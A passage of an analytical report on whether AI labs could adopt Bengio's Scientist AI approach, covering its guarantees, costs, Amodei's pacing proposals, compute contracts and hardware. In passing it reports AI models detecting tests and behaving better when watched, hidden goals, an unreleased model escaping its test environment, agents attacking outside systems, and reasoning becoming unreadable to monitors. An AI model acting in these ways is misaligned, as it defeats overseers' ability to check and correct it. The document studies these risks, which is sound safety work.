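Bengio proposes using one network for both planning and the guardrail, and training the two together. The network would also estimate how far to trust its own answers. Training would avoid pushing the planner into areas where the guardrail was unsure, and the system would reject actions there. This is better than letting an independently trained agent probe a fixed guardrail. It would work best if the network were unsure where it was wrong, but neural networks are often confidently wrong. Bengio says his formal guarantee doesn't depend on reliable uncertainty estimates. He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of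 mathematics can cover agents, but the July paper leaves their safety to future work, and LawZero describes agents as a subject of current research. The published theorem therefore covers only one component of the product labs would want to sell.

A goal might also develop inside the Predictor without appearing in its stated explanations. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could hold beliefs it never expresses in words. They reply that a hidden goal could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of false answers, which is unlikely according to the theorem. Their reply depends on the argument that R is small.

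### Whether a network can approximate the inference

The drug example had one unknown and two pieces of evidence. A real query could involve an enormous number of possible causes, and calculating the exact posterior would require summing over all of them. No computer could do this, so Scientist AI depends on a neural network learning to approximate the posterior.

A network can be trained towards an answer that nobody can calculate, because training can compare theories without knowing the total over all of them. Suppose the prior probability of a theory, multiplied by how well it predicts the data, comes to 0.006 for one theory and 0.002 for another. The first should get three times the probability of the second, whatever the total is. Training can penalise the network when it gets this ratio wrong. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a technique that Bengio helped to develop, learn in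 roughly this way.

The network can still miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to finding every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter, which measures height only where you are standing. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't miss what people already know. They also recommend wider safety margins where the estimates are uncertain.

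That 2025 paper said that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular subjects, with networks much smaller than frontier models. The July paper does not show that the methods work at frontier scale. It assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior as training continues, and leaves open how large the error would be with a given amount of computing power. It also sets requirements for labelling the data but does not supply a finished algorithm. In principle, more computing power should make the Predictor both more accurate and safer. But a lab deciding whether to switch would need to know how much is enough, and the lack of an answer is probably the largest technical gap in Bengio's case.

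### How large the alignment tax might be

Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. He and his colleagues argue that a good Predictor would retain all the information needed to predict the next token, using the same architectures, data and computing power, but they say they haven't tested this.

LawZero goes further and says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is true, accuracy is only part of what customers pay for. Scientist AI would also give up reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that earlier models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training before they could act usefully. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and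 what happened next. This might work, but a model that doesn't practise a task can't learn from its own mistakes, so it depends on other agents having made similar ones.

After training, the Predictor can improve an answer by averaging over several possible explanations, which takes extra computation. The guardrail would also withhold some harmless answers, particularly if the lab set wide safety margins. Wiblin estimated that the computing cost would double for a lab that kept its existing agent and added an equally capable Predictor to monitor it. Bengio agreed that this was roughly right, but said a guardrail may need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm.

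The safer method could even take fewer resources than the current one. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that learning how the world works takes less data than learning the answer to every question about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo became superhuman by generating its own practice games from them. A Scientist AI could similarly use its theories to generate training examples. But programmers gave AlphaGo the rules, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the rules itself.

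The clearest drawback of switching is that a lab seeking the mathematical guarantees could keep using its chips but not the weights of its finished models, which are among the most expensive things it has made with those chips. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch. He thinks fine-tuning an existing model with the new objective is worth trying, but it would lose the guarantees.

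### Experiments and money

The July paper reports no experiments on Scientist AI, but LawZero has published a related experiment on ordinary open models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by blanking out part of that activity or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Developers sometimes blank out activity in this way during training, so a model might be able to use it to tell that it is being trained. This result adds to the concern about current models behaving differently under observation, but the experiment did not test whether Bengio's alternative works.

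He described two kinds of test to 80,000 Hours. LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch on the new objective. It would also fine-tune a strong existing model and check whether deception fell without a loss of ability. He hoped the results would persuade companies to pay for larger versions. LawZero could not afford to build a state-of-the-art agent itself, so a company, a government or a very large donor would have to fund it.

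At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments. Bengio expected the total to reach hundreds of millions of dollars soon. Wiblin put the AI companies' combined spending on infrastructure and training at hundreds of billions. Even $100 billion would be nearly 3,000 times what LawZero had raised, so the lack of large-scale results is weak evidence against the method.

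Besides money, most safety researchers have another reason to work on other things, which Wiblin summarised with rough numbers: if fixing the worst flaws in current systems cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that reduces the risk four times as much as a new method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, and that trying his approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. If the fixes only cut the risk to 40%, a method that removed the rest would reduce it four times as much as the fixes did. Bengio suspects the fixes may work less well than they seem to, because the most advanced models can detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test.

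## The view that labs should keep the method and slow down

The leaders of most frontier labs take a third position, that developers can make the current method safe with enough care and time. They think a lab doesn't need to abandon its paradigm but should worry about how fast it moves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in two essays in September and November 2026.

Leaders at other companies hold similar views. On the day the second essay came out, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all backed the first essay within hours, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the two essays. Their support committed them to little,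 because most of the plan depended on governments and on companies acting together.

### Why Amodei would keep the method

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

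He also thinks a careful lab can improve the others, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works best for the leading lab, and he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can act coherently and deceive people, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He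 believes labs could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment. He came to see slowing down as urgent because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because AI agents had attacked outside systems that summer.

This gives labs a non-financial reason to keep their method. What researchers learn from one large transformer trained with reinforcement learning should apply best to the next model of the same kind. A lab that switched to Scientist AI could keep its chips, but much of what it knew about how models misbehave would no longer be useful, and it would have no experience with the new method's faults.

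But the comparison with bacteria also supports the opposite conclusion. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about those of 2026, today's models may be poor guides to systems far more capable than people. Nobody can be sure how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to those systems until they exist.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts his central claim. Mowshowitz agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But it doesn't follow that good work can make the risk acceptable. Suppose careless development of a very powerful system carried a 50% chance of catastrophe and careful development a 20% chance. Developers' choices would matter a great deal, but the method would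 still be far too dangerous to use. To show that care is enough, Amodei needs evidence about how low the risk can go under the current method.

### The promise to stop

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

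The statement is striking from the head of a frontier lab, but it leaves out most of what a policy would need. He doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to stop or who would judge that evidence. "Stop" could mean ending new training runs, withdrawing existing models from sale, or closing the company. The statement is also less formal than the commitments to pause unilaterally that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

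The condition is also very hard to meet. A person who gave safe AI only a 10% chance could still sincerely say that it was possible. Taken literally, the promise would apply only once the company had concluded that safe AI was impossible.

The promise also doesn't cover the case in which the current method can't be made safe but another one can. Someone who believed that would still think AI could be built safely, so the condition for stopping wouldn't be met. The natural response would be to change the method, which the promise doesn't mention.

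### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has taken three main steps without waiting for its rivals or for new laws.

Anthropic has given outside evaluators "employee-like access". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, names the nonprofits METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Amodei described the evaluators' job as checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. He compared them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. METR has already published one finding from its work on Anthropic, that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

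Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The rule is an experiment and applies to each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

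The last step is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. An earlier pause of several weeks did follow incidents involving Anthropic's models, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had also paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

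Parekh reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is real restraint. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would risk exposure by an insider. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they can see the training schedule and are free to publish what they find.

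These measures affect the pace of Anthropic's model development without changing how it makes the models. A company could keep all of them in place for years while training every model towards the same objectives.

### How much time the steps would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long these measures would delay very capable AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median figures for the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the group's model.

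| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These figures are for a wait that lasts throughout the period in which AI is taking over AI research. Lifland warns that they are highly uncertain.

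A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make a lab's research 10% faster. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does work that would have taken about 12.7 days with the new one, so it loses 1.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the lab would lose seven days. These losses add up across models, and they grow as each new model contributes more to building its successor. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

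The six-week pretraining delay has even less effect. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run can presumably start in January with better methods than they had in November.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can use up much of a lab's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The main benefit would then have to come from the security and alignment work the lab does during those weeks.

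Lifland supports the embedded evaluators, although they don't slow anything down by themselves. Without outside checks, the other two steps would depend on trusting the company.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on which models it covers. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day version applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a lab that improved its models in many small steps might seldom have to wait. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests closing this gap by requiring a wait as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete one. The waiting period would begin when the lab sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights.

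Lifland welcomes the waiting period and thinks it is useful for a lab to practise one, but he considers all these delays far too short. He and his colleagues don't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. They think getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. They would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an agreement.

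The group's own proposal for companies is a larger measure and might achieve more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year would most likely still be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

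Anthropic's steps so far would provide only weeks of extra time, which also falls short of Amodei's own target. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals wouldn't provide it. He expected that time to come from coordinated action, though, and he wants a government agency to have the power to lengthen the wait substantially.

A lab can also get more safety research done without slowing down, and that may sometimes be the better choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51% without delaying new capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability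 research did less than one percentage point better. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it doesn't test the slowdown of many years that Lifland wants. Gan also assumes that safety research works, which is the main point Amodei and the paradigm's critics dispute.

### Whether researchers can fix the faults

To defend its method, a lab has to show that researchers can reduce faults such as deception without replacing it. The closest thing to evidence in Anthropic's recent announcements is about security. Parekh reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. This is weak evidence about alignment, because an engineer can usually trace a security flaw to a particular program or setting, and critics complain that nobody can trace a trained network's goals in this way.

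If AI could speed up alignment research in the same way, the case for pacing would be stronger, because researchers could do more safety work in each month of delay. Anthropic's waiting period lets safety researchers use a new model for two weeks before anyone uses it to improve capabilities.

Testing a fix takes the least compute on small models, but a fix that works on them may not work on frontier models. A small model is less likely to recognise a test, so if it deceives less during testing, it has probably become more honest. A frontier model that scored better after the same fix might have become more honest, or it might have learned to behave well only when it is being tested. Bengio's worry about models that detect tests applies here. Larger models can also carry out longer and more complicated plans, so they may have faults that a small model is too weak to show.

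The kind of fault matters as much as the size of the model. People and AI both make progress more easily when they can measure whether a fix has worked. Researchers can't measure this for the failure that worries critics most, in which a capable system behaves well until it has a real chance to take control. They can build artificial versions of that situation, but they can't safely run the real one and count how often it goes wrong.

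Still, a lab could try a promising fix on its existing frontier models fairly soon, whereas getting Scientist AI's guarantees would require training a new model from scratch. If such fixes kept working as models grew, and outside evaluators found the same improvement in situations the models couldn't recognise as tests, the argument for keeping the paradigm would be much stronger.

### A small test of restraint

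Labs that keep the paradigm still have choices about method, and they have already faced one small test of whether they will limit themselves for safety. Because reasoning models write out their thinking, a person or another AI can read it and look for signs of bad intentions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations asked developers not to lose this advantage carelessly. They asked labs, in general terms, to study what keeps the reasoning readable, measure how useful it is for monitoring, and take this into account when deciding how to train and release models.

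A lab could lose readable reasoning if training penalises suspicious thoughts, because a model may stop writing them down and still act on them. A lab might also build networks that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers, which could be more efficient than words but much harder to read. Turning down a more efficient design to keep reasoning readable would be a modest alignment tax.

Labs seem to have mostly kept to the request. OpenAI still trains its reasoning models to think in words. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error gave the scoring code access to models' written reasoning during part of their reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to hide its thoughts. A lab can therefore agree with a limit on its methods and still break it by accident.

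So far, the labs have probably given up little through this restraint. Readable reasoning helps engineers find ordinary mistakes, and written reasoning has produced very capable models. Refusing a new technique is also much easier than giving up one that a lab's products already depend on. Restraint would be harder if a rival built a clearly better model whose reasoning nobody could read.

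## How much hardware, contracts and expertise would carry over

The case that labs are locked in depends on showing that much of what they have bought and learned would lose its value under a safer method. Outsiders can now check part of this claim, because in October 2026 Anthropic published details of its computing contracts in its Form S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public.

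Anthropic has put little money into equipment of its own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Because Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power, past spending on hardware can't tie it very tightly to its training method. Its future payments, software and staff's skills might.

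### What AI chips do well

A neural network spends nearly all its computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by the layer's grid of weights W, and applies a simple function f to the result:

y = f(Wx)

If x and y each hold 10,000 numbers, W holds 100 million weights, and the chip does 100 million multiplications and about as many additions for every token. Most of these steps don't depend on one another, so the chip can do huge numbers of them at once.

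Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) have thousands of small processors, plus special circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips pass numbers through a fixed grid of multipliers, so each number fetched from memory gets used many times. All these chips run large, regular calculations quickly but are slow when a program keeps branching unpredictably.

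Changing the training objective hardly affects the computation the hardware does. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights that chooses among 200,000 possible tokens needs about 600 billion operations to train on one token, or six per weight (two to produce the output and four to work out how the weight should change). Calculating the cross-entropy loss from that output takes only about a million operations. If the loss took a hundred times as many, the total would rise by less than 0.02%.

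Scientist AI would change more than the loss, because its Explainer has to write out possible causes for each record. Writing text uses a chip differently from training on text, since the model produces one token at a time and the chip must read all the weights from memory for each token. A chip that could do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 5 trillion bytes a second would need to do 200 operations per byte to run at full speed. If each weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, the chip would run at 1% of its capacity when writing a single text, and would have to write about 100 texts at once to reach full speed.

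Labs already generate text in bulk when they serve customers and during reinforcement learning, where a model writes many attempts at each task. A lab that dropped reinforcement learning for Scientist AI would replace one kind of bulk text generation with another. Nobody has tested Bengio's estimate that training would cost about the same, but there is little reason to doubt it as far as chips are concerned.

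A new architecture is a harder case, because a chip's speed depends partly on software tuned to a particular kind of network, and a new kind would start without most of that tuning. Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of FlashAttention, a way of calculating attention that suits how GPUs use their memory. Even a 1% improvement from such tuning would have saved about 17,200 of the 1.72 million GPU-hours it took to train the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 2.

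Researchers can sometimes redesign a network to suit the chip. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. It replaces attention with a running memory that the network updates at each token. Mamba's central step made little use of the chips' matrix circuits, so they had to write special GPU code for it. In 2024 they reworked the design so that most of that step became matrix multiplication, and the step ran two to eight times faster. A safer architecture might be adapted in the same way. But if it was safer because of some feature that GPUs handle badly, the lab would have to choose between keeping that feature and making the network faster.

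Yazdanbakhsh also describes EPIC, a family of processors from the 1990s that failed commercially. EPIC needed a new instruction set, and the market resisted because people had already written a great deal of software for the older x86 chips. An AI architecture that needed both new chips and new programming tools would face similar resistance.

A lab's present machines would be least useful for hand-written, rule-based systems. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and all the threads in a group have to do the same thing at the same time. If a program sends each thread down a different branch, the GPU runs the branches one after another and can slow to a thirty-second of its normal speed. Ordinary processors handle branching much better, and they also suit many of the proof searches that guaranteed safe AI would need.

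Even then, the buildings and the electricity supply would be useful. Some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. The company will therefore have to replace its chips several times during those deals, whatever it decides about training.

Anthropic also has experience moving work between chips. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's software assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment to build. Most of that investment should remain useful under any method that trains large networks, and it makes Anthropic less dependent on the quirks of one chip design.

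### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's compute commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars, though the totals in the press count different things. In October, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put them at at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The October filing left the overall total blank. An amendment on November 2 gave it as $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Another on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion, the figure in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

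Anthropic could leave some of its largest cloud contracts much more easily than others. The amounts and dates below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceXAI figures and most of the exit terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
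|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
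| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must make up the difference if it spends less than the minimum. It also leases chips from Broadcom under agreements that reach $161.2 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. It expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, an amount it leaves out of its table of obligations.

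SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the easiest supplier for Anthropic to leave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that a May filing by SpaceXAI's parent already described a 90-day exit for either side. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, so leaving would save about $37 billion a year. Based on the dates in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May if it gave notice as early as possible. SpaceXAI can give notice too, so Anthropic also risks losing the chips at a bad time.

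Another $213.8 billion of arrangements depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027, so these terms give it more freedom later than now.

### Why the contracts don't fix the method

A contract for computing capacity requires a lab to pay for chips, but the lab decides what to run on them. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average roughly $34 billion a year. Anthropic would owe this whether it kept using reinforcement learning, trained only Scientist AIs, or stopped training models.

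The lab would owe these payments whether it kept its current method or switched, so they are like a sunk cost even though the money hasn't been spent yet. If another method could use the same chips, the size of the commitments is not a reason to keep the current one.

Long contracts can make a switch cheaper. Suppose a lab must pay for $10 billion of computing a year, but its customers and research use only $6 billion of it. It could train a new kind of model on the remaining $4 billion of capacity without paying extra for chips. Anthropic, by contrast, is currently short of capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which Rijo reports cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A large experimental run would now take chips away from customers or other research, or require more of this expensive capacity. Switching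 would cost least after demand had fallen, but the lab would then also have the least revenue to pay for it.

Research already takes a large share of the chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945 billion as the cost of all Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure alone in the same months, so both figures can't be right. Forlini's figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter fits the lower total. Kahn's may include other research costs, such as salaries.

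Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, so research may have used about $6.5 billion of computing in six months. One per cent of that is $65 million, nearly twice what LawZero had raised when Bengio gave his interview. With that much, Anthropic could run the medium-sized experiments that Scientist AI lacks, and it would not have to break contracts or take chips away from paying customers.

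Replacing the main models would be much more expensive, and the timing of the payments would matter. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Payments would then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, bringing the total to $451.6 billion. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic could probably survive a weak year if it came soon. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice what the company's commitments require over the next 12 months. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. But if payments grow as planned, the same reserves would cover little more than one year of payments by the end of the decade.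 The contracts make Anthropic depend on high revenue, and this constraint will tighten the longer it waits to change its training paradigm.

The money suppliers have offered comes with narrower conditions. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its chips. Anthropic can't draw this money as cash, so it couldn't use the notes to buy different machines (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Zinner describes up to $20 billion from Google, which partly depends on revenue targets, and up to $15 billion from Amazon, which becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If a new training method brought in less revenue, Google could delay some of its money when Anthropic needed it.

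None of the published terms restricts the training objective. The evidence is incomplete, because the exhibits Rijo lists include a chip lease and the financing agreements but not the main cloud contracts, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. A secret clause about training methods still seems unlikely, because a cloud company earns the same rent whatever its customer trains, and American rules let a company withhold contract terms only if they aren't material to investors.

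### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's commitments are on a similar scale. In September 2026 Parekh put them at $750 billion, compared with $517 billion for Anthropic at the time. The two companies may count leases and optional capacity differently, so Anthropic's later total of $900.9 billion doesn't necessarily mean it has overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI's total also doesn't show how much it could cancel, or how quickly.

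OpenAI has gone further towards designing chips around its own models. In October 2025 it announced a plan with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, and said that designing them itself would let it build what it had learned from its models into the hardware. This should make the present method cheaper to run, but it could make a new architecture more expensive to adopt. The chips should work just as well if only the training objective changed.

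Google DeepMind is part of Google, which designs its own chips, called TPUs, and rents them to others, including Anthropic. If DeepMind switched to a method that couldn't use TPUs, Google could offer them to customers. SpaceXAI, which makes its own AI models, already does something like this by renting Nvidia chips to a competitor. While other companies are this short of computing power, a lab could recover much of the value of chips it owned but couldn't use. This would be harder if every lab switched at once, because nobody would be left to rent the chips.

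### Which skills would keep their value

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson drew the standard distinction between kinds of technical change in 1986, after studying the history of cement, airlines and minicomputers. A competence-enhancing change builds on what a company's staff already know, while a competence-destroying change makes much of that knowledge obsolete. When cement makers adopted rotary kilns in the 1890s, experience of running the old vertical kilns was of little use, but the longer rotary kilns that followed built on what operators had since learned. They found that newcomers tended to introduce competence-destroying changes, while established companies tended to introduce competence-enhancing ones.

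Adopting Scientist AI would preserve some of a lab's expertise and make some of it less useful. Engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working together and restart training runs when chips fail would do the same job under a new objective, as would those who make finished models run quickly and cheaply. But staff who design automatically scored reinforcement learning tasks would lose much of their present work, because Bengio's rule forbids training the Predictor on the results of its actions. They could turn some of their tasks into tests.

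The data teams would have the most to learn. They now choose and clean text for a network to imitate. For Scientist AI, they would have to label every record the way Bengio's plan requires and check whether the network's probabilities change sensibly with evidence. The lab would need more people who understand Bayesian statistics, but it could keep most of its engineers.

A study of companies that made equipment for printing circuits onto chips gives reason to be less optimistic. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found in 1990 that leading companies repeatedly lost their position to newcomers when the way the components fitted together changed, even though the components themselves changed little. The leaders' habits and teams still suited the old arrangement. Scientist AI would similarly keep the transformer and the chips but change how data, training, safety checks and the final product relate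 to one another. A lab might underestimate the change because so many parts would look familiar.

### How labs changed direction before

OpenAI has already abandoned major lines of research for commercial and scientific reasons. In its early years it was known for game-playing AI and robots. Its system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in April 2019, and in October that year its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. Meanwhile a small group was training transformers on text. The first GPT model appeared in June 2018, GPT-2 in February 2019, and GPT-3 in mid-2020, when OpenAI also began selling access to its language models. By July 2021 it had disbanded its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the robotics work, said a lack of data had held the work back.

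The change took about two years from the first GPT to a paid product, and three until the end of the robotics team became public. OpenAI ran the old and new work side by side until one was clearly better, and a lab would probably do the same with Scientist AI.

Much of the expertise carried over. OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, in 2017. The company used it to train the Dota players and the robot hand, and in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had also trained simulated robots using people's preferences between video clips, and this method became the basis for training chatbots on human feedback.

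The hardware changed more than the skills did. In 2018 OpenAI trained its Dota players on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores, which ran copies of the game, or 500 cores per GPU. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced for OpenAI's research in 2020 had 10,000 GPUs and 285,000 CPU cores, or fewer than 30 per GPU. OpenAI could change the mix easily because it rented its machines and had no large business depending on them. It is now far bigger and has customers who rely on its models, so the episode is better evidence about whether researchers can retrain than about whether the whole company could move as fast.

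Google changed faster, but it was combining skills it already had, which is much easier than developing a new method. It merged DeepMind, famous for its game-playing systems, with its Google Brain research group in April 2023 and released the first Gemini models that December. Google Brain had helped invent the transformer, and both groups had already trained large language models.

The shift to reasoning models spread fastest. OpenAI released a preview of its first, o1, in September 2024. Google followed with an experimental model in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and Anthropic in February. These rivals needed five months or less to release something similar, although some had surely started before o1 appeared. OpenAI itself had taken longer. It published research on checking each step of a model's mathematical reasoning in May 2023, sixteen months before the preview.

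Labs could move this quickly because they added training to base models they already had. Scientist AI would need a new base model, and a lab would have to work out how to label the data and how performance improves with model size before it could sensibly commit to a frontier-scale run. The earlier changes suggest that a lab that wanted to switch would need one to three years, and the lower end is more likely if small models had already worked.

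### Whether AI-written code would help

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so changing methods should take less staff time. A new objective requires new data tools, training programs and tests, and a new architecture requires new low-level code for each type of chip. AI agents can draft much of this code and translate the low-level parts from one type of chip to another. They can also explain a new field to researchers moving into it. A lab that once needed to hire a hundred specialists might now need ten to direct and check the work.

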